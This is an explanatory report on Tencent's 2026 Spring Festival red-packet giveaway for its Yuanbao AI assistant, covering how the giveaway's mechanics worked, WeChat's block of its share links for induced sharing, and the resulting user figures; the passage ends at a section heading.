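# Tencent's one-billion-yuan Yuanbao red-packet giveaway, Spring Festival 2026

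## What was Yuanbao, and why did Tencent turn to red packets?

Yuanbao is an AI assistant app that answers questions and does small tasks in conversation. It is made by Tencent, the Chinese internet company behind the messaging app WeChat. In February 2026, Tencent gave Yuanbao's users 1 billion yuan (about US$140 million) in cash, in random amounts of up to 10,000 yuan. The giveaway ran over the Spring Festival, the holiday around the Lunar New Year, and was modeled on the red packets of money that Chinese families exchange then. Ma Huateng (Pony Ma), Tencent's chairman and chief executive, hoped to repeat the success of WeChat's own red packets in 2015. Yuanbao's audience jumped over the holiday and fell back afterwards, and by September the app ranked fourth among China's AI assistants, according to the Phoenix news site (凤凰网) article *大喊“生死存亡”，马化腾终于坐不住了* (2026).

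### Red packets, on paper and on the phone

A red packet, *hongbao* in Mandarin, is a small envelope with banknotes inside, coloured red for good luck. Elders give them to children and unmarried young people at the New Year, employers give them to staff, and guests bring them to weddings.

WeChat launched its virtual red packets in January 2014. Alipay, the payment service of Tencent's rival Alibaba, and the microblog Weibo already had their own versions, but people had sent only 1.64 million yuan through Alipay's over the previous Spring Festival, according to Global Voices' *WeChat users send virtual envelopes worth real money for Chinese New Year* (2014). WeChat had the advantage that families and friends already used it to talk to each other.

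A paper envelope passes from one person to another, but a WeChat user can send a packet to a whole group chat. The sender can make all the shares equal, or set only a total and a number of shares and let WeChat split the money at random among those who open the packet. Some members of the group may get nothing. *Online Red Packets* (2017), a large empirical study of gift-giving on WeChat, attributes the random version's popularity to this element of lottery.

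WeChat's red packets caught on quickly. People sent 20 million in the first two days of that Lunar New Year, according to the South China Morning Post's *WeChat red envelopes help drive online payments use in China*. *How WeChat redefined rituals in a digital multiplatform age* (Lu, 2021) gives 8 million users and 40 million packets for the holiday, or five packets per user. The sums were small, since WeChat capped each packet at 200 yuan, and users sent their own money.

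The next year, companies put up the money. During the 2015 Spring Festival Gala, state television's Lunar New Year's Eve show, viewers shook their phones 11 billion times for a chance at a share of 500 million yuan in cash and coupons, according to TechNode's *WeChat payment clear winner in Tencent Alibaba digital lucky money war* (2015). Yuanbao's giveaway comes more from that promotion than from the family envelope, since in both promotions a company paid strangers and chance set the amount.

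### An assistant without a settled home

Tencent launched Yuanbao on 30 May 2024. The name is the Chinese word for the gold and silver ingots of imperial times. The app ran on Hunyuan, Tencent's own large language model. Such models learn from huge amounts of text to produce answers in ordinary language.

Yuanbao has belonged to two of Tencent's business groups. It started in the Technology and Engineering Group. Around the Spring Festival of 2025, Tencent moved the team to the Cloud and Smart Industries Group, which sells computing and software to businesses, and put it under Wu Zurong, a veteran of the messenger QQ and the video-conferencing service Tencent Meeting. This account comes from 网易's *腾讯AI内部赛马，元宝为何输？* (2026), an analysis on the portal NetEase. *马化腾:希望元宝重现2015年微信红包时刻*, a Securities Times report by 吴 (2026), dates the move to January 2025 and presents it as a promotion from technical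 testing ground to the front line of Tencent's AI applications. For a time after the move, the team released a new version every day on average.

WeChat sits in a third group, with its own managers and rules. 刺猬公社's *微信封禁自家“兄弟”红包，打的什么牌？* (2026), a commentary written during the giveaway, calls WeChat and Yuanbao siblings that get no special treatment from each other. A December 2026 analysis from 网易 argues that the arrangement left Yuanbao's purpose unclear. The app was supposed to introduce the general public to AI, which required an identity and user relationships of its own, as WeChat has, but also to promote Tencent's cloud business by bringing in corporate customers. It relied on WeChat for traffic without being part of WeChat's group. The analysis was written with hindsight, so its claim that Yuanbao's decline was foreseeable should be treated with some caution. But the two products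 do belong to separate groups, and this mattered within days of the giveaway's start.

Yuanbao's first big rise owed a good deal to another company's model. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, became a sensation at the beginning of 2025, and Tencent responded by offering DeepSeek's model inside Yuanbao alongside its own technology. Daily users rose tenfold after that, according to the summary attached to Caixin's *China’s AI App Developers Lure New Users With Digital Red Envelopes* (2026). 凤凰网 is cooler about the episode: users increased, but the distance to the leader, ByteDance's assistant Doubao, stayed large. (ByteDance also owns Douyin, the Chinese sister of TikTok.)

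Besides offering Yuanbao as an app, Tencent built it into dozens of its other products, including QQ Music, Tencent Meeting, and the comment sections under WeChat's articles and short videos, according to 吴. WeChat users could come across Yuanbao there without installing it. This gave Tencent reach but did little for Yuanbao's public standing. Dao Insights' *Big tech, Red packets and the race for AI user loyalty* calls this an "optics problem" because rivals had visible apps, while Tencent's AI seemed tucked away inside products people already used.

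### How far behind it was

An app's daily active users are the people who use it on a given day, and its monthly active users are those who use it in a given month, each counted once. Someone who opens Yuanbao every morning therefore adds as much to the monthly total as someone who opens it only once, to collect a prize. Because a giveaway can raise the monthly figure without creating a habit, the daily figure, followed over some weeks, is the better guide to whether people have stayed.

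Companies publish their own user totals only when they choose to, and most comparisons between rivals rely on estimates from QuestMobile, a Chinese research firm. A QuestMobile market survey, reposted as 天天值得买's *QuestMobile 2025全域AI应用市场报告* (2026), separates standalone phone apps, AI features inside other apps, and web pages on computers. In March 2025 these had 591 million, 584 million and 209 million monthly users respectively. Under this division, someone who asks Yuanbao a question under a WeChat video counts as a user of a feature inside another app, not of the Yuanbao app. QuestMobile's ranking of AI apps also excludes the assistants that phone makers build into their handsets, according to 三言财经's *机构：豆包上半年月活超3.8亿，跻身全网APP前16* (2026).

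Another data provider, Xsignal, adds app and web users together. It counted 528 million monthly users for Doubao in June 2026, according to *AI App半年考* (杜 and 罗, 2026) in the Beijing News, while QuestMobile's ranking for the first half of that year listed 382 million. Both figures could be right, but comparing one provider's figure for Yuanbao with the other's for Doubao would be misleading.

With that in mind, Yuanbao's position before the giveaway looks like this:

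| App | Monthly users, September 2025 | Weekly users, 8–14 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao | about 172 million | 155 million |
| DeepSeek | about 145 million | 81.56 million |
| Yuanbao | nearly 33 million | 20.84 million |

The weekly figures are QuestMobile's, as printed in TMTPost's *Tencent's Pony Ma Finally Throws Down the Gauntlet in AI Battlefield*. The monthly figures are rougher. The two larger ones were calculated back from the September 2026 totals and yearly growth rates in 网易. Yuanbao's comes from an AI-generated Caixin digest that doesn't identify who measured it. It is reasonably consistent with Yuanbao's 20.84 million weekly users in December, and the ranking doesn't depend on its exact value. Yuanbao was a distant third in both columns, with Doubao five to seven times its size.

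Yuanbao's third place was also under threat from Alibaba, which had given its assistant the name Qwen in November 2025. By late January, Caixin put that app above 30 million monthly users. Yuanbao had about that many in September, and had needed well over a year to get there.

### What Pony Ma told the staff

Tencent announced the giveaway on 25 January 2026. The next day Ma addressed the company's annual staff meeting, and AI was the main subject. He said he hoped the 1 billion yuan would bring back the WeChat red-packet moment of eleven years earlier. 吴, TMTPost's *Tencent to Roll out New AI-driven Social Feature for Its Yuanbao App* and Wallstreetcn's *Yuanbao AI Spring Festival 1 billion red envelopes* (2026) all report the remark.

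The comparison had particular appeal for a company in third place, because Ma was recalling a time when holiday money had helped Tencent narrow a rival's lead. In 2015 Tencent was also behind, that time to Alipay in mobile payments. *Gift Contagion in Online Groups* (2019), a study of red packets in WeChat groups, links their popularity to the rapid growth of WeChat's share of that market.

He also admitted that Tencent had lost ground in AI. 凤凰网 quotes him as saying "我们其实行动慢了" ("we actually moved slowly"). TMTPost reports the same admission and adds that Ma named AI infrastructure, the computing and data systems on which models depend, as a weak spot. A commentary by 刺猬公社 reports a harsher remark from the meeting, that Tencent had been the last to enter AI and was still catching up, but does not name the speaker. It also gives an explanation that circulated inside the company, that Tencent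 had long built itself around product engineering and had neglected AI research as a whole.

Ma had sounded much more comfortable in January 2024. According to 凤凰网, he told staff then that Tencent was not among the leaders but "at least not too far behind", and predicted that no AI-native app would reach a large scale within a year or two. The market grew faster than Tencent had planned for, and by December 2025 Doubao alone had 155 million weekly users.

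Tencent had begun to overhaul its AI work before the speech. In 2025 it set up separate departments for language models and for models that also handle images and sound, according to the business school IMD, and at the end of the year it added three more for AI infrastructure, AI data and data computing. It hired Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, as chief AI scientist. Ma told staff that since Yao arrived, the company had rebuilt its research team and brought the Hunyuan and Yuanbao teams closer together. He said AI was the only area in which Tencent was investing heavily.

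Ma defended Tencent's policy on AI in WeChat, in contrast to his admission about infrastructure. *Tencent’s Ma Praises Alibaba’s Qwen Integration* (Zheng, 2026) reports him saying that WeChat's adoption of AI "appears relatively slow" because Tencent did not want to put a single central AI entrance into the app and preferred to let users decide where and when to use AI. He reassured staff about both WeChat and infrastructure, telling them that Tencent's style was "to move forward steadily, step by step".

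Tencent's policy on WeChat partly explains why it offered cash. WeChat had 1.154 billion monthly users in QuestMobile's ranking for the first half of 2026, roughly 35 times as many as Yuanbao had the previous September. Turning WeChat into a chatbot would have been the shortest route to a mass audience. TMTPost argues that Tencent did not dare, because any radical change to an app so many people depend on could drive them away. If WeChat was to stay as it was, Tencent had to persuade people to install another app, and a chance to win 10,000 yuan gave them a strong reason to do so.

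Ma also told staff that Yuanbao would soon add Yuanbao Pai, a group chat feature in which the AI takes part, and that he was testing it himself. *Tencent tests AI social networking* (Li, 2026) describes an assistant that members could ask to summarise a conversation or to keep the group to its exercise or reading plans. Ma wanted to build on Tencent's strengths in communication and people's existing relationships. Group chats and red packets both give users a reason to invite friends, which a chatbot used alone does not.

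Tencent had not run a cash giveaway of this kind for years, and it had usually done well by waiting. The investor Zhu Xiaohu, quoted by TMTPost, said that in twenty years Tencent had never burned money to experiment ahead of others. It let them find the market, then overtook them with a better product and more traffic. Dao Insights reads the giveaway as a sign that waiting had become dangerous. If people got used to taking their questions and errands to Doubao or Qwen, they would have less reason to start in WeChat or QQ, and Tencent's hold on their attention would weaken. On this reading, Tencent spent the 1 billion yuan defensively, to get people into the habit of using Yuanbao before they formed one with a competitor. The same analysis warned that cash can buy attention "but not loyalty".

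## How did the giveaway work?

Tencent paid people to open Yuanbao each day and gave them chances at larger sums for using the AI and getting friends to join in. It announced the giveaway on 25 January 2026. *2026年春节红包大战打响* (杨, 2026), a China Securities Journal report, gives the dates as 1 to 17 February, the last of which was Lunar New Year's Day. Tencent's own totals, relayed in Deep News' *Tencent Reveals Data on 1 Billion Yuan Cash Red Packet Campaign*, fit these dates. They cover a "16-day period" from the launch to midnight on the 17th, so Tencent presumably stopped counting as the final day began.

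### The daily packet

Participants needed version 2.55.0 or later of the Yuanbao app, according to 刺猬公社. Anyone who had only come across Yuanbao under a WeChat article therefore had to install the app, and most existing users probably had to update it. Tencent was taking reservations by 26 January. Wallstreetcn reports that people who reserved got extra draws, which gave them a reason to install the app before they could collect any money.

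Users could collect a cash packet every day just by logging in, according to 杨. Huang (2026), in *Sticking to the principle of "not disturbing users"*, quotes an internal Tencent letter stating that people could take the basic packet without collecting cards or asking friends for help. 刺猬公社 treats the letter as unconfirmed, but this detail matches 杨's account.

Yuanbao users could collect the day's packet just by logging in, while a holiday giveaway by the search company Baidu took more effort. Baidu offered 500 million yuan through its own AI assistant between 26 January and 12 March. Users earned packets by playing through a story built from nearly 200 AI effects, and they could also collect cards over four rounds. Baidu promised a 10,000-yuan prize to the first 1,000 people who completed a set that included rare cards.

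Tencent released new packets at midnight. According to Deep News, users claimed them fastest then, and some stayed up for them. Collecting every login packet required logging in on seventeen separate days. Analysts at the bank Citi, whose research note 杨 cites, thought this repetition was the point of holiday red packets, more than the size of the subsidy. They suggested that seven to ten days of frequent use might be enough to make people dependent on an AI assistant. By that estimate, seventeen days left enough time for a habit to form, though Tencent may have had other reasons for the giveaway's length.

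### Earning draws

For a chance at more than the daily packet, users needed draws, each of which gave them one try at a random prize on the giveaway page. They unlocked draws by completing tasks, and 杨 gives chatting with the AI as an example. Making pictures was probably another, since Tencent counted images made in the app's "Create" section as completed AI tasks. That section had more than 400 holiday templates, according to Deep News' *Tencent Unveils New Spring Festival Red Envelope Feature in Yuanbao App*, so users could make a picture without thinking up a prompt.

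Users could also earn one more draw for each person who claimed a red packet through their share link, up to a limit of 30. Sending the link did not earn a draw if nobody claimed a packet through it.

Here is how a day might have gone, assuming that each AI task was worth one draw:

| What the user does | Draws earned | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Logs in and takes the daily cash packet | 0 | 0 |
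| Asks the AI a question | 1 | 1 |
| Makes a New Year picture | 1 | 2 |
| Posts a share link in a family group, where five relatives claim | 5 | 7 |
| Posts another in a neighbours' group, where 40 people claim | 25 | 32 |

The last 15 neighbours added no draws because the user had already reached the limit. The two group chats still supplied 30 of the day's 32 draws and took less effort than the two AI tasks. For anyone with large group chats, posting links was by far the easiest way to get more draws.

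It is unclear whether the limit of 30 draws reset each day. 刺猬公社 describes it as the maximum for the sharing task and mentions no period. If the limit was daily, a user could have earned up to 510 draws from friends over the seventeen days and would have had a reason to keep posting links in the same groups. If it covered the whole giveaway, the heaviest sharers could have reached it on the first morning and stopped.

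Across the whole giveaway, though, sharing can have produced only a small part of the draws. People claimed shared packets more than 210 million times, by Tencent's count. At one draw per claim, that is at most about 6% of the 3.6 billion draws. The proportion may well have been higher in the first few days, before WeChat blocked the links. The links also helped Tencent by putting Yuanbao in front of people who had never opened it.

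### What people could win

杨 lists three main kinds of prize: ordinary cash packets, shared packets and "Little Horse Cards" worth 10,000 yuan each.

The ordinary packets held random sums, and a typical one must have been tiny. If the entire 1 billion yuan had been split across the 3.6 billion draws, the average would have been 0.28 yuan, or about four US cents. The true average was lower because the same pool also covered the other packets.

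A shared packet held money for several people. The user sent it to friends, who claimed portions until it was empty. It worked like a red packet in a WeChat group, except that Tencent supplied the money. Roughly 34 million people made 210 million claims, about six each, so one person could evidently claim from several packets. They emptied more than 21 million packets, which held at most about ten portions each on average.

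The Little Horse Cards were the headline prize. *Ma* means horse, 2026 was a Year of the Horse, and the same character is Pony Ma's surname. Li points out that WeChat launched its first red packets in the previous Year of the Horse. 杨 puts the number of cards at 100. Together they were worth 1 million yuan, or 0.1% of the pool.

Someone won the first card 44 seconds after the giveaway opened. On New Year's Eve, 16 February, Tencent released another 100, which it called "New Little Horse Cards", and users claimed them all within eight hours. If these were also worth 10,000 yuan each, the top prizes totaled 2 million yuan, or 0.2% of the pool.

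Users were very unlikely to win a card, even if they earned many extra draws by sharing. The first 100 cards were spread over 3.6 billion draws, or one card for every 36 million draws. If every draw had the same chance, a user who earned 510 draws from friends would have had about a 1 in 70,000 chance of winning one of those cards, compared with 1 in 1.2 million for a user with 30 draws.

### Packets for talking to the AI

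Tencent also hid money in conversations with Yuanbao, in what it called blessing packets. Users opened them by giving the assistant a suitable phrase or answer. Some packets required words containing "horse", while others required users to fill in a blank, recite a poem, or answer a question about music, mathematics or physics. Users opened voice versions by shouting "giddy-up" or singing *Tao Ma Gan*, a song named after the pole that herders use to catch horses.

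Users soon made a joke of the horse theme, coming up with "blessings" such as Ma Dongmei (a character in a film comedy), Ma Baoguo (a self-styled martial arts master) and Ma Yinglong (a brand of haemorrhoid ointment). Users opened blessing packets more than 64 million times in total.

Users had to speak or write to the assistant to get these packets, so they had more contact with the product than they did through a share link. This was still weak evidence that anyone found Yuanbao useful, because a person could shout "giddy-up" at it every day without ever asking it for help.

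Tencent kept adding to the giveaway while it ran. Around 6 February it announced an activity that paid users cash for interacting with the Yuanbao character in the app. This activity may have overlapped with the blessing packets. Tencent also handed out surprise packets more than 11 million times in the new Yuanbao Pai group chats.

### Getting the money out

Users could withdraw their winnings straight to the balance in their WeChat wallets, where they could spend the money like any other.

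Winners could not withdraw their money immediately. The giveaway opened on 1 February, and Huang describes 4 February as the first withdrawal day. People who won in the opening minutes therefore had to wait about three days, which gave them a reason to keep the app. During that wait, on 2 February, Yuanbao crashed for a time. Tencent attributed the crash to a sudden surge in traffic.

When withdrawals opened, WeChat was still the place where winners received their money, but that same morning it stopped opening Yuanbao's share links.

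## How did Yuanbao use WeChat, and why did WeChat block its links?

Yuanbao's sharing task depended on WeChat. The assistant had no social network of its own, while more than a billion people already used WeChat to talk to friends and relatives. Tencent could also advertise Yuanbao to them directly. According to 网易, many users installed Yuanbao over the holiday only after repeatedly seeing promotions for it in WeChat.

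WeChat's group chats were probably more useful to Yuanbao than the advertising. Families, offices, apartment blocks and school classes already had group chats, so a user could reach dozens of people with one message. *Yuanbao Party Falls Short of Meeting Tencent’s Great AI Expectations* (Ma Jinnan, 2026) describes the message as telling recipients that someone they knew had sent them a cash red envelope. ("Yuanbao Party" is another name for Yuanbao Pai.) Tencent supplied the money, but the message resembled the packets that people had been sending each other on WeChat since 2014.

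Ma Jinnan thinks Tencent chose to compete through these relationships because ByteDance had already secured the main AI role in the Spring Festival Gala, and fighting for that role would not have been worth the cost. Tencent instead used the social network it already owned and started its giveaway two weeks before the broadcast.

Yuanbao also paid out winnings through WeChat's wallet. Many people already used the wallet in shops and to send red packets, so a prize from an unfamiliar app was easier to trust and spend. A typical recipient saw the offer in WeChat, claimed the money through Yuanbao and spent it through WeChat.

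### How one link becomes hundreds

A simple example shows why a reward of one draw per claim fills group chats so quickly. Suppose that someone posts a packet with ten portions, which is close to the average size, and ten people claim it. Three of the ten want more draws, so each of them posts a packet too. If the same thing happens every time, the numbers grow like this:

| Round | People posting a link | Claims in this round | Links posted so far |
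|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 30 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 | 90 | 13 |
| 4 | 27 | 270 | 40 |
| 5 | 81 | 810 | 121 |
| 6 | 243 | 2,430 | 364 |

After six rounds, the first packet has led to 363 more links and 3,640 claims in total. The growth depends on how many of the ten claimers post a link themselves. If only one did, there would be six links in all after six rounds, and if the average were below one, the chain would eventually die out. The extra draws gave people a reason to post when they might otherwise have just taken the money.

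Real chains must have slowed down sooner than this one because groups overlap. An aunt who is in three family chats is a new recipient only in the first, though she sees the links in all three.

Ma Jinnan reports that some users created "AI red-envelope mutual-aid groups", where members could post as many links as they liked and keep them out of their other chats. If 31 members all claimed from one another, each would reach the limit of 30 draws, even with no interest in an AI assistant. With ten portions to a packet, this would take 93 messages and 930 claims.

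Thirty average draws were worth less than 8.4 yuan, or about US$1.20, although the chance of a 10,000-yuan card made them look more attractive. The person who posted a link got the draws, but each post notified everyone else in the group. Someone in a chat with a hundred neighbours could interrupt all of them for a few yuan, and had little reason to stop before reaching the limit.

By 2 February, the giveaway's second day, the links had flooded work, neighbourhood, family and alumni groups, according to Ma Jinnan. Groups expelled members for breaking their rules against spam. Huang adds that some people left groups because of the links. This was awkward for WeChat, which had spent years adding ways to quiet group chats, such as muting notifications and folding chats out of sight.

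People were already predicting that WeChat would step in. Some joked that its founder, Zhang Xiaolong, would not long tolerate a promotion that reminded them of Pinduoduo, a shopping app known for getting customers to recruit their friends. Others thought the campaign would hurt WeChat itself if it continued unchanged.

### The morning of 4 February

According to Huang, users discovered the block before WeChat explained it. When they tapped a Yuanbao link in a chat, they saw a notice that the page had content that induced people to share or follow. They could reach the page only by copying the address into a browser.

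WeChat published its explanation at 10:26, according to 刺猬公社. It had recently announced a campaign against "third-party violations" because excessive marketing had surged around the holiday, and users had complained about Yuanbao in particular. WeChat said the giveaway used tasks and red packets to induce people to send links to groups frequently, and that this disrupted the platform and harassed its users. It therefore immediately stopped the links from opening directly in WeChat.

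刺猬公社 reports that WeChat blocked the links after the announcement. Both accounts place the two events on the same morning, and the accounts may differ only because WeChat did both within a short time.

Yuanbao's team replied a little over ten minutes later on the social network Xiaohongshu. It said it was urgently changing the sharing method and would release the change as soon as possible so that users could keep claiming packets. In its reply, the team did not dispute that the links broke WeChat's rules. It may well have expected the block, since Tencent staff had reportedly been discussing the problem for two days.

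The exchange puzzled and amused people online. Some commented that WeChat had finally blocked its own brother's red packets, while others asked whether the two apps were not from the same family. Tencent owns both, but separate business groups with different interests run them. Yuanbao's group needed new users for its assistant, and when it looked for them in WeChat chats, WeChat's group had to deal with the complaints.

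The rest of Tencent may well have known about the campaign in advance. 刺猬公社 quotes a person close to the company as saying that staff had discussed it internally over many rounds. The sharing rule was simple enough that anyone familiar with WeChat's policies could have seen the problem beforehand. Perhaps the planners expected an exception or thought the links would spread less aggressively than they did.

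### The rule against induced sharing

WeChat's rules for external links cover links that people open in WeChat but that lead to pages run by someone else. They forbid what WeChat calls induced sharing, which means offering users a reward for passing on a link. *WeChat responds to blocking Yuanbao* (2026), a post on the programmers' site Juejin, cites the rule as clause 2.1.2 and mentions payments and red packets as examples of such rewards. The post reads like a chatbot's answer, so the clause number may be wrong. But Huang and 刺猬公社 both describe the same prohibition and connect it with Yuanbao's extra draws.

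Yuanbao's sharing task fits the definition closely. A user shared a link and received a draw if someone claimed a red packet through it. In practice, rewarding claims rather than posts made the problem worse, because it gave users a reason to choose their largest groups, to post again if the first message got no response, and to ask people to tap.

Tencent staff reportedly offered another defence in the unconfirmed internal letter that Huang quotes, which the news site The Paper covered on 2 February. According to the letter, the basic packet had no entry condition, so the giveaway was "fundamentally different" from the malicious marketing that WeChat wanted to stop. The letter described this judgment as preliminary, and it included a promise to keep monitoring the giveaway and listen to users.

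The letter's defence holds for the daily packet. Yuanbao did not withhold the whole prize until a user had recruited enough friends, as some holiday promotions do. But WeChat objected to the links, and Tencent was still rewarding users for spreading them, because the extra draws depended on getting other people to claim. The letter's argument would have been much stronger if Tencent had offered the daily packet without the sharing reward.

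The quoted passages don't identify which team wrote the letter, and either could have referred to "the platform" and its consistent opposition to induced sharing. Either WeChat's managers wrote it and changed their minds within two days, presumably as complaints accumulated, or Yuanbao's side wrote it and WeChat's managers rejected the argument.

According to the letter, WeChat was open to activities that benefited users without extra conditions, including those run by third-party apps. If WeChat had accepted the defence for Yuanbao, it would have had trouble refusing it to Baidu or Alibaba. Each company could have offered a small unconditional gift and then rewarded users for posting links in WeChat groups. The same groups would have filled up with several companies' promotions at once.

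Huang also argues that an exception for Yuanbao would have damaged WeChat's credibility. WeChat had restricted other companies' reward links for years, and exempting Yuanbao would have made those restrictions look like a way to keep competitors out. On this view, an exception could have hurt WeChat more than the block could have hurt Yuanbao.

### From links to codes

Yuanbao switched to password red packets on the same day, according to DoNews, a Chinese technology news site. A password red packet is a piece of text containing a code. The recipient copies the text, opens Yuanbao and enters the code. Since the message contains no link, WeChat's block on Yuanbao's web addresses does not stop it.

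Recipients now had to take several steps instead of tapping once. This would have been a minor nuisance for existing Yuanbao users, but it was a bigger obstacle for people who had never used the app, the group Tencent most wanted to reach. A grandmother could just tap a link, but to use a code she had to know what it was for, find and install Yuanbao, and then go back to the chat to copy the text. Many people in her position would probably have asked a relative for help or given up.

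Even a moderate loss of recipients slows this kind of sharing a great deal. Suppose the extra steps deterred half the people in the earlier example, so that five claimed each packet instead of ten. If three in ten of them still posted packets of their own, each packet would lead to an average of 1.5 more instead of three. After six rounds there would be about 21 links instead of 364, a reduction of about 94%. If two thirds of the recipients gave up, each packet would lead to just one more, and the number of new links per round would stop growing.

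These percentages are only illustrative, but they show why the block could help WeChat's users even though Yuanbao could continue with codes. The codes still produced messages in groups, but there would be fewer if fewer recipients joined in and sent their own.

They also help explain why Huang called the block a heavy blow to the giveaway. 刺猬公社 was less pessimistic, noting that Yuanbao had ranked first among free apps in Apple's Chinese store for four straight days, up from between fifth and tenth before the giveaway. The links had opened normally from the early hours of 1 February until the morning of the 4th, roughly a fifth of the sixteen days in Tencent's final count. Those days probably accounted for more than a fifth of the links' value, because the offer was new and most groups had not yet tired of it.

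Tencent's total of 210 million claims from shared packets covers both the links and the codes, so it can't show how much sharing fell after 4 February. Yuanbao lost its easiest way to recruit users. The rest of the giveaway, including the wallet and the daily packets, worked as before, so people still had reasons to open the app that didn't depend on a friend.

### Baidu, Qwen and the question of fairness

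WeChat also blocked links to Baidu's red packets on 4 February, again for induced sharing, DoNews reports. It then blocked share links from Alibaba's Qwen, which was giving out shopping coupons for the holiday, and later stopped people from copying Qwen's share codes in chats, according to Particle.news' *Qianwen Extends Festival Giveaway to Feb. 28, Expands to Hema and Tmall*. (Qianwen is Qwen's Chinese name.) Tencent said it applied the same enforcement to all similar promotions.

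Good evidence supports that claim. WeChat acted against Yuanbao before it acted against Qwen, even though Pony Ma had publicly staked a good deal on the giveaway. Baidu's promotion had started on 26 January, so its links ran for nine days before WeChat blocked them, while Yuanbao's ran for less than four. This is not what one would expect if WeChat had wanted to give Yuanbao a head start over Baidu. Baidu's links may have lasted longer because they annoyed fewer people, but that would also fit WeChat's explanation that it was responding to complaints.

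WeChat had restricted another Tencent service in similar circumstances eight years earlier. In February 2018, it announced that it would stop several platforms from using red packets and other rewards to get people to share on Moments, WeChat's social feed, over the Spring Festival. *WeChat Bans Share-to-Moments by Other Platforms Over Spring Festival* (Dou, 2018) lists the news app Toutiao, the online shop JD.com, the takeaway service Ele.me and Tencent's own sports site, sports.qq.com, among the platforms affected. The rule behind the 2026 block therefore predated the AI giveaways.

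The less charitable reading is that WeChat was protecting its own traffic. Tencent owns the groups where all these companies wanted to advertise, and it decides which promotions count as harassment. Yuanbao might still win any user whom Qwen or Baidu failed to recruit through WeChat. A ban on reward links can apply to everyone equally and still hurt competitors more, because they have no other way into those groups. Yuanbao was already available in the comments on WeChat articles and videos, and its winners' money still went to WeChat's wallet.

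The restriction on Qwen's codes is harder to assess than the block on its links. Copying text is a basic function of a chat app, and a code doesn't send anyone to an outside page unless they choose to use it elsewhere. But if the code carries the same reward for sharing, it can fill a group with the same unwanted messages. If WeChat treated both apps equally, it would have restricted Yuanbao's codes too. Particle.news mentions a restriction on codes only for Qwen, while the block on Yuanbao's links is well documented, so Tencent's assurance of equal treatment is weaker evidence on codes than on links.

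The two readings are also compatible. *WeChat responds to blocking Yuanbao* suggests that WeChat could have faced an antitrust investigation if it had blocked links from ByteDance's Douyin while allowing Yuanbao's, since Chinese regulators had been pressing internet platforms to open up to one another. The post's apparent origin makes it poor evidence of what WeChat's managers were thinking, but the reasoning is sound. Enforcing the rule against Yuanbao made it easier for Tencent to defend enforcing it against everyone else. Tencent could give up some of its own links and still benefit from keeping competitors' links out.

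Even-handed enforcement better explains the block on 4 February. WeChat already prohibited rewards like Yuanbao's, users had complained, and WeChat treated Baidu the same way that day. A wish to protect Tencent's AI business would not explain why WeChat disrupted that business's most expensive promotion in its first week. However, Yuanbao and its competitors did not necessarily have equal access to WeChat's users, because the rule limited only one way of reaching them and Tencent had others.

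WeChat added another Yuanbao feature in May, well before any assistant of its own was ready for the public. According to DoNews, people could now forward the messages in a group chat to the Yuanbao app, which would summarise the ones they had not read or turn the messages into an expense sheet or a travel plan. Unlike the share links, which had drawn people from WeChat groups to Yuanbao by offering them money and had filled the groups with messages, the new feature brought them there to deal with messages they already had.

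## How many people took part, and what did they do in the app?

Tencent published its results over two days. On 17 February, Lunar New Year's Day, it released a report on the giveaway. The next day it announced that Yuanbao had passed 50 million daily users and reached 114 million monthly users. Deep News' *Tencent Reveals Yuanbao App Achieves 50 Million Daily and 114 Million Monthly* relays the second announcement, and KrASIA's *Yuanbao exceeds 50 million DAUs* gives the same totals. (DAUs are daily active users.)

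Several of Tencent's figures are easy to mistake for the number of people who took part:

| Tencent's figure | What it counts | What to keep in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Over 3.6 billion | Draws on the main giveaway page | One person could make dozens |
| Over 1 billion | AI tasks that users completed in the "Create" section | One person could complete many |
| Over 34 million | People who received a packet that someone else had shared | Some already used Yuanbao |
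| 49% | Active participants from third-tier cities and smaller places | Tencent gave no earlier figure to compare |
| Over 50 million | People who used Yuanbao in a day | Tencent did not name the day |
| 114 million | People who used Yuanbao in a month | One visit was enough |

Neither release, as Deep News relays them, includes a count of participants, but a range can be worked out from other figures. At least 34 million people took part, because that many received a shared packet. The total can't have been much above Yuanbao's 114 million monthly users, since anyone who collected money had to use the app. Yuanbao had only about 33 million monthly users the previous September, so most of the 114 million probably came for the giveaway, and the number of participants is likely to be nearer the upper limit.

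Shared packets reached fewer people than the uproar on WeChat might suggest. Even if all 34 million people who received one became monthly users, they would make up only 30% of Yuanbao's 114 million. At least 80 million others already used the app or came to it another way, perhaps through Tencent's advertising or news of the giveaway. Some people may also have seen a link in a group and installed the app without claiming that packet. Deep News reports that "Have you exchanged yet?" became a popular phrase on social platforms. If it referred to swapping packets, many of the 34 million were probably already taking part when they received one.

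The figure for smaller cities also needs care. Chinese marketers sort cities into informal tiers, with Beijing and Shanghai in the first and many lesser-known provincial cities in the third and fourth. Tencent had reason to want users there, because an assistant needs more than students and office workers to become a mass product. 刺猬公社 notes that older people and minors made up a considerable part of Doubao's daily audience, and that several users said people in their family chats were familiar with Doubao.

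Many people who work in large cities return to smaller hometowns for the Spring Festival. If Tencent went by the location of the phone, it counted them as small-city users. Without a figure from before the holiday, the 49% can't show that the giveaway brought Yuanbao to a new part of the country.

### Did the totals include Yuanbao inside WeChat?

The 114 million would mean much less if it included people who had only asked Yuanbao a question under a WeChat article. The Chinese and international versions of WeChat had 1.418 billion monthly users combined at the end of 2025. If 6% of them had tried the assistant that way in a given month, that would be 85 million people.

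Tencent probably meant the app alone. Deep News' account of the announcement attributes both totals to the Yuanbao "application". On Tencent's March 2026 earnings call, president Martin Lau called Yuanbao "our own AI chatbot app" and described its features before discussing the AI in WeChat as a separate effort. The giveaway also gave people a reason to install the app, which makes a jump of this size plausible even without counting WeChat's article readers.

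This is still an inference, since Tencent does not seem to have published a definition. Tencent's *Announcement of the Annual Results for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* (2026) tabulates user numbers for WeChat and QQ, and specifies that QQ's figure covers mobile devices, but it has no row for Yuanbao. Such a row would have shown what Tencent counts, although the table stops at 31 December and so would not have captured the February jump. The word "application" also leaves some doubt, because it could cover Yuanbao on computers as well as on phones.

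If the monthly total covered the thirty days up to 18 February, it included twelve days before the giveaway began and would count anyone who opened Yuanbao once in late January and never came back. On a day with 50 million users, about 64 million of the month's users did not open the app, although Tencent was offering money for more than half of that month.

### A few draws a day

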